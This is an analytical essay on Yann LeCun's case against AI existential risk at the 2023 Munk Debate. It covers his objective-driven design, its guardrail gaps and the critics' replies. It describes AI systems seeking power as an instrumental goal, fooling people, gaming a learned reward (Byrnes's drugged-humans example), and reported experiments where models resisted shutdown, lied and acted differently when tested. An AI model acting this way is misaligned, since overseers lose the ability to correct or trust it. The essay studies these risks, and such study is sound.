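# Yann LeCun's case against AI existential risk at the 2023 Munk Debate

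## The motion, the four speakers and the audience vote

On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers met at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto to debate the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The Munk Debates, a Canadian charity, hosted the event, and its chair, Rudyard Griffiths, moderated.

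An existential threat, or existential risk, is a danger of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who fear one from AI are mostly thinking of superhuman AI, which would outperform people at practically all intellectual tasks. LeCun's position was unusual because he agreed with his opponents that machines would surpass human intelligence, but held that engineers could build them to stay under control. His proposed design was objective-driven AI, in which a system acts only by planning to satisfy objectives its builders have set.

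LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on neural networks. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Mitchell worked on AI, cognitive science and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute and had written a book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Tegmark was a physicist and machine-learning researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies.

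OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made the question topical. In March 2023 Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes one of the letter's questions, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Two months later hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Tegmark both signed, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A week before the debate, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported the survey finding in its title alongside LeCun's view that the existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous".

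According to Karl von Wendt's (2023) LessWrong forum post, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and then a brief rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. Von Wendt takes existential risk from AI very seriously and calls himself heavily biased, but he thought the debate was fair.

### "Not zero" and "negligible"

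Griffiths chose the word "existential" to set a high bar. In interviews he recorded with the speakers before the debate, published by The Hub (2023), he defined it as the end of human civilisation, or damage from which civilisation could never regain its earlier course. On stage he used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. It covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent destruction of its potential for a desirable future. Under either definition, losing control of their future permanently would be an existential catastrophe for people even if they all survived.

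The definition specified how bad the outcome had to be, but not how likely. Tegmark told the audience, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." LeCun called the risk "negligible". Both remarks appear in *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a LessWrong post that opens with the observation that, on a very literal reading, the debate was not really about the motion.

LeCun and Tegmark could both have been right, because a risk can be negligible without being zero. According to von Wendt, LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Most people would call a risk that small negligible. But von Wendt reads Tegmark as putting the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. By arguing only that the risk was not zero, Tegmark made his side of the motion easy to defend but said little about the interesting disagreement, which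 was over how large the risk is.

A separate dispute is how small a risk must be before people may ignore it. A commenter on *Munk AI debate* (Steven Byrnes, 2023), another LessWrong post, multiplied a 0.0001% chance of extinction by eight billion people and argued that the resulting 8,000 expected deaths should make anyone careful about saying that all will be well. Another commenter objected that demanding near-certainty of safety comes close to "Pascal's mugging", where a tiny probability of an enormous harm overrides all other considerations.

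Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sides with Bengio and Tegmark, lists five ways in which the speakers talked past each other. One was over whether to count future safety work when estimating the risk. LeCun saw no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to a city where an outside observer can call the danger of a spreading fire small because such fires are rare, but the fire chief, whose crews and codes keep them rare, has to think about the danger constantly. Bengio made much the same point on stage, telling LeCun that proposing safety solutions implied "there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

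In the comments, Byrnes parodied LeCun's view by saying that humanity would die out if everyone jumped off a cliff at once, but nobody campaigns against this or funds research to prevent it. He added that the parody pointed in the right direction. LeCun thought that people and institutions behaving as they normally do would be enough to keep AI safe, so the two sides differed over how much unusual effort safety would take.

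Byrnes faults all four speakers and the moderator for also drifting into policy, because whether a danger exists is a separate question from what governments should do about it. He rates the risk as very high himself, but was weakly against the ban on large training runs that others had recently proposed.

### The case for the motion

Tegmark described three routes to catastrophe in his interview with The Hub. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the hall, writes in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* (2023) that the same three were presented on stage.

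One route is misaligned goals. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users actually want, and Tegmark feared a system that relentlessly optimises something slightly different. He said people have usually driven other species extinct this way, as a by-product of pursuing another goal, such as when they cut down the rainforest where animals lived to make money. Another route is malicious use, in which an AI perfectly obeys an owner who wants to kill. Tegmark pointed to American mass shooters, who try to kill as many people as they can, and asked what one of them would do with a superhuman AI.

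His remaining route was competition, which he thought people discuss far too little. It requires neither a faulty machine nor a murderous owner. If superhuman AI does every job better than people, companies that keep human workers lose to companies that replace them. The same pressure then applies to chief executives, generals and governments. People end up controlling nothing and are no longer needed in the economy.

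Tegmark argued that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius", the amount of damage a technology can do. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, found this speculative and complained that he gave no credible mechanism for how extinction would follow. The complaint has some force against his competition argument, where his last step, from human uselessness to extinction, was only that things "could end badly". But Tegmark did not need that step under the definition Griffiths used, which counts a permanent loss of control as existential.

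Bengio's case rested more on timing. The abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had changed his mind about how far off superhuman AI was, and he now thought it might arrive in 5 to 20 years. He told The Hub he was struck that the recent advances had needed only more computing power and data, not new science. Current systems still lacked deliberate reasoning, which he calls System 2, but many groups were working on it. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself.

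His worry about later systems was that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it has to survive until it achieves the goal. Researchers call survival in this case an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with another. To survive, the agent benefits from controlling its surroundings, including people, whom it may need to please or fool. It has this reason to seek control even if no builder gave it a wish for power. Bengio added that specifying what we want from a machine is very hard, so some mismatch between the intended and actual goals is likely from the start.

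Von Wendt's post at first gave Bengio's estimate of the existential risk as 10 to 50%. Bengio corrected this in the comments, writing that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, not for catastrophe. It came from an informal show of hands he had asked for at a workshop of reinforcement-learning researchers, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

### Mitchell's case against it

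Mitchell denied that the fear had any scientific basis. On stage she accepted that AI had made incredible advances but warned against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". She told The Hub that the systems of 2023 had no desires or agency of their own. They learned passively from text, she said, and had none of the understanding that people build by acting on the world from infancy.

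Mitchell also distrusted the reporting on AI. Newspapers had repeated the claim that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Mitchell said that a human tester had suggested hiring a worker and typed everything in, and that the model could not access the web. Misuse by bad actors was the only scenario she found at all plausible, but she doubted it too, because a complex society has many layers that protect it from a sudden shock.

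Byrnes answers that a danger can be real before anyone has a validated model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships drawing closer each year, nobody could calculate the odds that the aliens would wipe us out, but it would still be wrong to call those odds "obviously negligible." The analogy is effective against a demand for quantitative proof, but less so against Mitchell's other claim, that nothing resembling the fleet is in sight.

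Byrnes reads Mitchell as nearly certain that dangerous AI is more than 30 years away, and thinks nobody should hold such a view with 99% confidence. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was an obscure corner of the field and people boasted of home computers with eight megabytes of memory. Byrnes agrees with Mitchell that language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, are a dead end. But other researchers were already working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and whatever else she might think was missing. Thirty years is also well within the foreseeable future for anyone planning infrastructure or a pension.

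Mitchell's most distinctive argument is against what she calls the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. In the usual story, someone tells a superhuman machine to fix climate change and it does so by eliminating people. Mitchell replies that intelligence includes understanding what a request means and why someone makes it, so a machine that took the order so literally would be too stupid to count as superhuman. She had used a form of this argument against the computer scientist Stuart Russell in a Munk Debates podcast, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) announced in February 2021. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a LessWrong post, reports her saying that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean even when our instructions are incomplete.

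Byrnes's strongest reply in his post is that "common sense" covers both facts, such as mice being smaller than elephants, and values, such as it being bad to murder your friend and take his belongings. A high-functioning sociopath understands both perfectly well but isn't motivated by the values. Unless researchers make a specific effort and find new technical ideas, Byrnes expects the same of AI, which could know exactly what we meant and not care.

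This defeats the inference from intelligence to good behaviour, on which Mitchell's argument depends, but it does not show that indifferent machines are likely. A commenter on von Wendt's post made the same point about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The commenter thought the thesis was almost certainly true but almost no evidence of danger, because it only describes what is possible. LeCun can accept Byrnes's distinction and answer that engineers will design machines to care.

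Mitchell also argued, in both her opening and her closing, that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation, bias and other harms that AI already does. Byrnes objected that by this logic climate change distracts from obesity, and any problem distracts from every other. Some of the problems also overlap, since nobody can easily inspect large trained models, whether they recommend videos or run a company. A reader protested that attention and money are limited and that setting priorities matters. Byrnes agreed, but said that the priority depends on whether the chance of extinction is nearer 10% or "1-in-a-gazillion". The distraction argument therefore depends on Mitchell already being right that the risk is tiny.

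### How the two opponents of the motion differed

LeCun and Mitchell shared a side and not much of an argument. The table combines how Byrnes and von Wendt understood the four positions.

| Speaker | When AI might match or surpass people | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Superhuman AI perhaps in 5 to 20 years | Above 10% |
| Bengio | Superhuman AI perhaps in 5 to 20 years | No figure |
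| LeCun | Human-level AI perhaps in 5 to 20 years, though not from language models | About that of an asteroid wiping us out |
| Mitchell | Not in the foreseeable future | Negligible; she declined to give a number |

LeCun's view on timing was closer to his opponents' than to that of his partner, Mitchell. He thought language models lacked essential components and that other research, including his own, could supply them. In Byrnes's reading, Mitchell expected that research to fail too. LeCun has since given a shorter timeline. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he is optimistic that human-level AI could come within 5 to 10 years.

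If Mitchell is right that superhuman AI is very far off, LeCun's safety design is not urgent. If LeCun is right about the timing, Mitchell loses her main reason for calm, and the case against the motion depends on whether his engineering would work. Byrnes complains that all four speakers spent too long on dates and language models, since the motion mentioned neither. An existential threat can exist today even if the harm is a century away, as with a giant meteor on course to hit Earth in 2123.

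### The vote

Before the speeches, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. The electronic voting system failed at the end. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, saw no clear majority, and told the audience they would get a ballot by email. Von Wendt counted the people visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie.

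An early result put support for the motion at 61% to 39%. The organiser later posted 64% to 36%, according to a commenter on von Wendt's post. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3-point swing and names the Con side, LeCun and Mitchell, as the winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a gain of 4 points. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% would be 3.8 points, which rounds to 4, but the rounded shares, 67% and 64%, differ by 3.

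The result is very weak evidence of whether the debate changed anyone's mind. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people returned the email ballot, and those who did may not resemble those who voted in the hall. If no one had changed their mind, but 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents had replied, the count would still have been 64% to 36%. Chance could also produce a difference of this size if only a few hundred people answered.

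A swing of 3 points does not mean that 3% of people changed their minds, although Munk Debates (2023) described it that way in a notice. For example, 20% could have moved one way and 17% the other.

Several people still tried to explain the shift. Von Wendt suggested that Mitchell's flat dismissal made LeCun look like the moderate on stage. Jonah Wilberg, in an online comment about the debate, thought that an audience used to press coverage of the danger might have been hearing detailed counter-arguments for the first time. Byrnes noted that both sides appealed to the audience's emotions as well as its reason, which is probably good for winning debates and bad for finding the truth. These explanations are all plausible, but the shift may not have happened at all.

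The vote also cannot show which arguments persuaded anyone. Gans was firmly against the motion before and after the debate, for reasons that no speaker had given. One was that a superhuman machine would face the same control problem with its own upgrades that humans face with it, and so would have reason to improve itself slowly. He found all four speakers too superficial to convince him. LeCun, who was on his side, made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to solve AI's short-term problems.

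## Objective-driven AI: the design LeCun said would be safe

LeCun agreed with his opponents that the AI systems of 2023 were unsafe. In his interview with The Hub before the debate, he called autoregressive language models, which write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, "intrinsically unsafe". He bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that were easier to control and could reason and plan.

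LeCun had a replacement in mind. He told Griffiths that "we haven't built" it, "so we don't know if it works." Moments later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

### The case against language models

A month after the debate, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a talk at MIT, gave a mathematical reason for thinking language models were doomed. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

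P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer has about a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula wrongly assumes that every token is equally risky and that no error can be corrected. In real text, most tokens are easy to get right given the ones before. If only 5 tokens in 100 carry the 1% risk, the answer is correct about 95% of the time. A model can also correct a mistake a few lines later. If every token carries the 1% risk but the model corrects nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and a 100-token answer is correct about 90% of the time.

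LeCun could reply that e only covers errors from which the answer never recovers. That makes the formula much harder to dispute, but e is then no longer the rate at which models make mistakes, and the argument doesn't rule out that e is tiny or shrinks as models improve. *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful, But AI Still Can't Learn* (Gairola, 2026) reports that LeCun has since acknowledged that AI excels in mathematics Olympiads. Solving those problems takes many steps, and one bad step can ruin a proof.

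He may not have used the formula in Toronto. Video Highlight's machine-made summary of his opening statement goes directly from the point that current systems may be uncontrollable to his own design, but it could easily have omitted the formula.

### How the design works

The design comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He called it a position paper and said that other people had already proposed almost all of its ideas. His contribution was to put them together. The main parts are:

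- **Perception**, which estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings.
- **The world model**, which predicts the state that would follow from an action.
- **The intrinsic cost**, which gives each state a number for how bad it is. LeCun compares high numbers to pain and low ones to pleasure. Builders hard-wire this part, and learning cannot change it.
- **The critic**, which learns from experience to predict future intrinsic costs, so that the system can judge a situation without simulating everything that might follow.
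- **The actor**, which searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted total cost.

The actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, the cost modules score those states, and the actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total. Once it finds a sequence with a low total, it carries out only the first action or first few, observes the world again and replans. Engineers have used this method, model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that it learns the world model and part of the cost.

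In symbols, the actor looks for the actions a[0], …, a[T−1] that minimise

C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

Here s[t] is the state at time t and Pred is the world model. The cost of a state is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, the TC terms are the critic's learned costs, and the weights u and v set how much each term counts.

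A chatbot could work the same way. In the MIT slides, it first plans the content of its answer, with guardrail costs for things like factuality and toxicity, and a language model then turns the plan into words. So LeCun's design still includes an autoregressive model, which could make wording errors after the guardrails have been applied to the plan.

LeCun's claim that the design is safe depends on the planning loop. If a system can act only by minimising its cost functions, builders can make it safe by including safety in those functions. But the 2022 paper also describes a fast mode for when planning would be too slow. The system trains a reflex-like policy to imitate the results of its planning, then acts on that policy alone. It doesn't use the world model or the cost functions in this mode, so no guardrail checks an action before it happens.

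The weights are another weakness, because a module called the configurator adjusts them to suit the task, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect even if it is immutable. LeCun could permanently fix the weights of the safety terms and check reflex actions before the machine carries them out, but those checks would slow the reflexes, which are meant to be fast.

### Penalties, hard constraints and wrong predictions

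LeCun has described guardrails in two incompatible ways. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violating a hard-coded behavioural constraint as one of the intrinsic costs, along with damage to the agent. This makes a guardrail a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. But in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that builders could hard-wire the objectives so that the system would be unable, "by construction", to produce anything that broke the guardrails. Such a guardrail is a hard constraint, which rules out a plan whatever its benefits.

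A robot might have to choose between a fast route and a slow one, taking whichever has the lower penalty. The slow route's penalty is 35, and the fast route's is 20 plus 100 times the chance of hitting someone. If the chance of a collision is 0.9 and the robot's world model estimates this correctly, the fast route's penalty is 110 and the robot takes the slow one. If the model puts the chance at 0.1, the fast route's penalty appears to be only 30, so the robot takes it and hits someone nine times out of ten, even though its builders gave it a sensible objective.

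The penalty can also fail when the predictions are perfect. The two routes score the same when the chance of a collision is 15%, so a robot that correctly predicts a 10% chance will take the fast route. To lower that threshold to 1%, its builders would have to raise the penalty from 100 to 1,500.

A hard constraint against any plan with more than a 1% chance of a collision would do better. It would stop the robot even if the world model wrongly estimated the chance at 10%. But if the model estimated 0.5%, the constraint would let the robot through, because it applies to the predicted risk, not the actual one. Safety "by construction" can therefore guarantee only that the robot's predictions satisfy the constraint.

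As a partial remedy, LeCun suggests in his slides planning for the worst plausible outcome rather than the average one. The worst outcome on the fast route has a cost of 120, so the robot goes slowly even if it predicts that a collision is unlikely. This only works if the world model includes a collision among the possible outcomes. Planning this way could also make the robot useless, since almost any action could conceivably hurt someone.

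Searching through many plans adds to the danger. Suppose the actor considers 1,000 dangerous plans and the world model wrongly predicts that 1% of them are safe. The actor will choose one of those ten if it also scores best on the actor's objectives. The slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

### Machine emotions

According to Video Highlight's summary, LeCun also said in Toronto that builders could hard-wire emotions such as empathy into these systems to make them more controllable. He meant emotions in the technical sense of the 2022 paper, where pain is a high intrinsic cost now and fear is the critic's prediction of a high cost later. The robot in the example would feel fear in this sense if its critic had learned that fast routes through crowds lead to high costs. Empathy would be a term that lowers the cost when the machine perceives joy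 in people nearby.

Erez Firt, who manages a centre for the humanities and AI at the University of Haifa, objected in Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* that any emotions a machine had would come from a non-human body and culture, so nobody should count on them to resemble ours. He also took LeCun to be predicting conscious machines, but LeCun's definition does not require consciousness, and a panel summary by Thoughtful Technologist reports that LeCun attaches little importance to it. Firt's main doubt still applies, because a term that responds to signs of joy may not amount to caring about people.

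### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes wrote in *Munk AI debate* that LeCun's belief in this design was probably the biggest reason they disagreed about existential risk. Byrnes thought the design would produce human-level machines that pursued their own interests "with callous disregard for humanity". He gave his technical reasons in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023).

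The 2022 paper does not specify the intrinsic cost in detail, but it suggests ingredients such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying human company. Byrnes argues that the first three would work against human control. If a robot dislikes having a low battery and realises that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to sweet-talk them, or to get into a position where it can recharge without asking. LeCun had earlier told the BBC that there would be no Terminator scenario because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger.

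Leaving out these three drives would not be enough. Byrnes thinks a machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a goal like designing a better solar cell would lead to the instrumental goals Bengio warned of. People have hunger and curiosity and can still be lovely colleagues, but most people also have innate drives towards kindness, which nobody knows how to write as code.

To see whether LeCun's social drives would work, Byrnes imagined a straightforward way to build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a neural network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. If the robot then strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin drips, so delirious that they thanked it again and again, the network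 might predict the highest ratings for joy, company and praise, and the lowest for pain. Byrnes does not claim the robot would certainly do this, but he sees no strong reason to believe it wouldn't do something like it.

The underlying difficulty is generalisation. The network has to score situations unlike any the raters saw, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any the machine has tried. Because the actor searches for low costs, it will tend to find cases where the network or the critic is wrong. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that edits films of happy people until some odd texture produces an absurdly good score. Making the intrinsic cost immutable stops the machine from tampering with it, but also preserves any mistakes in it.

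A commenter pointed out that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes the world model's internal representations as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease one of the two problems, but thought it could make the rating much harder because people would have to judge internal states they cannot interpret. The representations also change as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost module has to stay fixed.

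Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the internal states into text, and letting the upper levels of the world model change so slowly that they would be almost the same after five years. Slow learning would give people time to keep up with the machine, but a company that adopted it would struggle against competitors that didn't. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post replying to Byrnes, also proposes changes to the architecture.

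Byrnes thinks there is probably a way to make powerful machines care about people, because human brains sometimes produce kind people. But he objects to the order of the research, because engineers could work out how to build the machines, and perhaps publish the method, before anyone knows how to make them care. He would halt the rest of the programme until someone had solved that problem.

LeCun usually answers such worries by saying that people who can build these machines will also be able to give them good objectives. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he said that instrumental goals would matter only in a "fantasy world" where brilliant designers gave their machines "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He made a similar argument with the AI researcher Andrew Ng in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. In his MIT slides,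 he adds that people already have long experience of designing objectives for "human and superhuman entities" through lawmaking.

This does not answer Byrnes. The objective in his example is not moronic, since its ingredients come from LeCun's own list. The comparison with law making is not very reassuring either, because companies find loopholes that legislators then have to close. A better defence is that LeCun's paper was an early sketch, and a missing specification does not prove that a good one cannot be written. But an early sketch does not justify LeCun telling an interviewer that he had a solution and wasn't worried.

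### The 2026 dispute over goals

LeCun and Bengio returned to the subject in February 2026, around the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Bengio told the audience that advanced systems in controlled experiments had tried to resist shutdown, lied to achieve their goals and behaved differently when they knew they were being tested. He thought instructing such systems to be helpful and harmless was not enough, and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand and predict the world without goals or intentions.

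LeCun rejected this entirely in a Facebook post, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He doubted that a system with no objective could be useful. He agreed with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason. He thought the danger was that they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted systems that could only fulfil the goals people gave them, within safety guardrails.

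The experiments Bengio described do not settle which of them is right. A language model might resist shutdown because it is pursuing a goal, or because it is imitating people, who generally don't want to die.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "objective". Engineers train any predictor to reduce its errors, and in that sense even Bengio's system would have an objective. But a system can predict without choosing actions to change the world. The world model in LeCun's own architecture only predicts, and the system starts to pursue goals when builders connect that model to a cost and an actor. Bengio's proposal is roughly to leave out the cost and the actor.

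A system without goals could still be useful, because a person could ask it what would happen under various plans and then choose one. LeCun's case for goals is stronger if people want machines that act by themselves, since those machines need some way to choose between actions. But a machine that can only fulfil its goals will fulfil a badly written goal as exactly as a well-written one, which is a problem for his argument.

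### The design and the bet in late 2026

LeCun has left Meta and is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*. He first used the name at Meta for the kind of AI he wanted to build. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying that his team pronounced "AMI" like the French word for "friend" and used it to mean systems that learn world models from sensory input and plan actions to fulfil an objective. He still says the guardrails make such systems "safe by construction", as Digital Watch puts it.

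The results LeCun presented at MIT in 2023 mostly concerned perception. They came from JEPA, a method that trains a system to predict an abstract description of what is missing from its input rather than every detail. An image version trained quickly and seemed to beat methods that reconstruct the missing pixels, and another version estimated motion in video. Work on planning at several levels of detail was still limited to toy problems. These results support his view that machines can learn about the world this way, but none of them involved testing a guardrail. Nobody has yet built a human-level system on his design, so nobody has tested its guardrails on a machine capable of finding the gaps in them.

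The bet runs until June 2028. LeCun is losing so far, because the most capable public AI systems in December 2026 are still large language models. Gairola reported that LeCun called them "incredibly useful" in February but pointed out that no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, though a 17-year-old can. He had used the same example in the 2022 paper.

LeCun was partly right that systems able to reason and plan would come next, but he did not expect developers to get so much of this from language models. Digital Watch reports his complaint that these models use the same amount of computation for every response, however hard the question. Developers have since trained them to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, with longer chains for harder questions, though the models still generate these one token at a time.

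## Why LeCun called the risk negligible, and the replies

LeCun also had an argument that did not depend on his own design. He told The Hub before the debate that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People will build superhuman AI step by step, starting with systems about as smart as a mouse. Nobody will switch it on one day by surprise.
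2. Engineers can make each system safe before they build the next one, as they did with turbojets.
3. If engineers can't make superhuman AI safe, nobody will build it.
4. Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, so a machine that outsmarts people won't want to rule them.

The safety engineering LeCun proposes only works if progress is gradual. If the engineering fails anyway, he relies on people refusing to build the machine. If they build it regardless, he relies on the machine having no drive to seek power.

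### Starting with a mouse

LeCun said in the same interview that general intelligence was "not going to just emerge". People would have to build it deliberately, and the early versions would be much less intelligent than humans. They would run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and people could turn them off. He said a machine that surpassed human intelligence as soon as someone switched it on was science fiction. He added that in 2023 it was hard enough to keep the best systems running for an hour without a crash.

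*Munk Debate on AI* defends this as an empirical approach to safety and suggests it may be the most realistic one. Developers learn things from testing real systems that they could not have worked out from theory alone.

In the month of the debate, Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* described the scenario that worried him most, in which someone finds a better algorithm, runs it on the huge data and computing resources that companies already have, and gets a system far more intelligent than people or any other AI. Those in charge of it would have "something like dynamite in their hands". Bengio did not say this would happen. He agreed with LeCun that slow growth would give society a chance to adapt, but he didn't think anyone could count on it. LeCun told The Hub that very large models had properties that were "somewhat unexpected but not entirely surprising", which is in tension with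 the idea that builders get only what they explicitly build.

LeCun has been mostly right about this premise so far. AI has improved through a long series of models since 2023, and none went overnight from below human level to far above it at everything. But gradual progress can still be fast, and it doesn't help much if safety work can't keep up. Tegmark described the problem to The Hub as a race between the power of AI and the wisdom with which people manage it.

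### Turbojets

LeCun's favourite comparison was with the jet engine. He argued that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Engineers later put enormous resources into making turbojets safe, and people now fly without worrying about them.

Bengio wrote in his FAQ that he used to think exactly like this, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 shortened his timeline, which had been 20 to 100 years. With over 100 million people using ChatGPT, he thought AI was well past the Wright brothers' stage. He also denied that safety rules have to wait for the finished technology. People proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, decades before the bomb, and international rules on biological agents don't depend on knowing which pathogen someone might use.

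According to Video Highlight's machine-generated summary, Tegmark used his opening statement to disagree with LeCun's tweet that iterative refinement would make AI safe. Tegmark thought refinement worked for less powerful technologies but would fail for superhuman AI, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it.

The history of jet aircraft shows what he meant. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in service. Two of them broke up in mid-air in early 1954, killing dozens of people. Investigators recovered wreckage and traced the cause to metal fatigue, and other manufacturers learned from the finding. If the first serious failure of a superhuman AI killed everyone or took control permanently, people could not investigate it and build a safer model.

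LeCun can reply that engineers will make their mistakes early, on systems too weak to do much harm. This is a good reply if the lessons carry over to stronger systems, and some should, such as how to build a secure test environment. But engineers most need to know whether a system would seize control if it were able to, and they can't learn that from a system too weak to do it.

Even a small risk at each step adds up. Suppose developers take ten steps beyond the point where a mistake could be fatal, and each step has a 1% chance of going irrecoverably wrong. The chance that at least one does is

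1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

To keep the total risk to 1 in 100 million, the figure Tegmark gave for an asteroid, the risk at each step would have to be about 1 in a billion. Engineers can sometimes reach very low failure rates, but they need long experience with a machine to confirm them.

Bengio remarked on stage that proposing a fix means admitting there is a problem. This is a weaker objection, because LeCun assumed that the work would get done. But LeCun also told The Hub that it would be "a difficult, arduous engineering project", so the comparison is a poor reason to be complacent about it.

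### "You just don't build it"

LeCun had a fallback if the engineering failed. A week before the debate he told reporters in Paris, as Taylor quotes him, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." As a precedent, he told The Hub that people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets in the 1950s, and that the American government funded a big rocket project called Orion. The promise was incredible, he said, but people dropped these ideas because they were too dangerous. He added that nobody would want a dangerous machine, so only a person with bad intentions had any incentive to build one.

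The precedent is weaker than it sounds, because Project Orion's engineers did not just decide to stop. The project, a plan to propel a spacecraft by exploding nuclear bombs behind it, ended soon after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. LeCun told the reporters in Paris that keeping AI research "under lock and key" would be a mistake, but in his own example governments had done something similar. The same governments also built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, knowing how dangerous they were.

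Bengio's FAQ answers an objection worded almost exactly like LeCun's. He replies that people can be greedy or malicious, or may sincerely believe something false. They may not realise that a machine is unsafe until they have built it. They may also knowingly take a risk, as physicists did when they tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. It didn't, so the example shows that clever people will take such risks, but not that they judge them badly.

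His other example was fossil fuels. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* recalled him pointing out on stage that oil companies had known about global warming. In the FAQ he cites Stuart Russell's account of how these companies deceived the public for decades for profit. About a year later, Bengio wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that he had since debated LeCun many times and had learned about powerful lobbies working against regulation.

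The two precedents differ in who gets hurt. A nuclear car would be hard to sell because it endangers its driver, while petrol, which slowly harms mostly other people, sells very well. An AI system that makes money for its owner while raising a small risk for everybody is much more like petrol, and LeCun's claim that people won't want dangerous machines does not apply to it.

Some of the people building AI already say that it may be unsafe. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune interview with LeCun, mentions a viral post by Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that employees at these companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the interview, LeCun complained that the companies' chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, were telling the public much the same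 thing. He called Amodei "completely deluded" and blamed the fears on paranoia.

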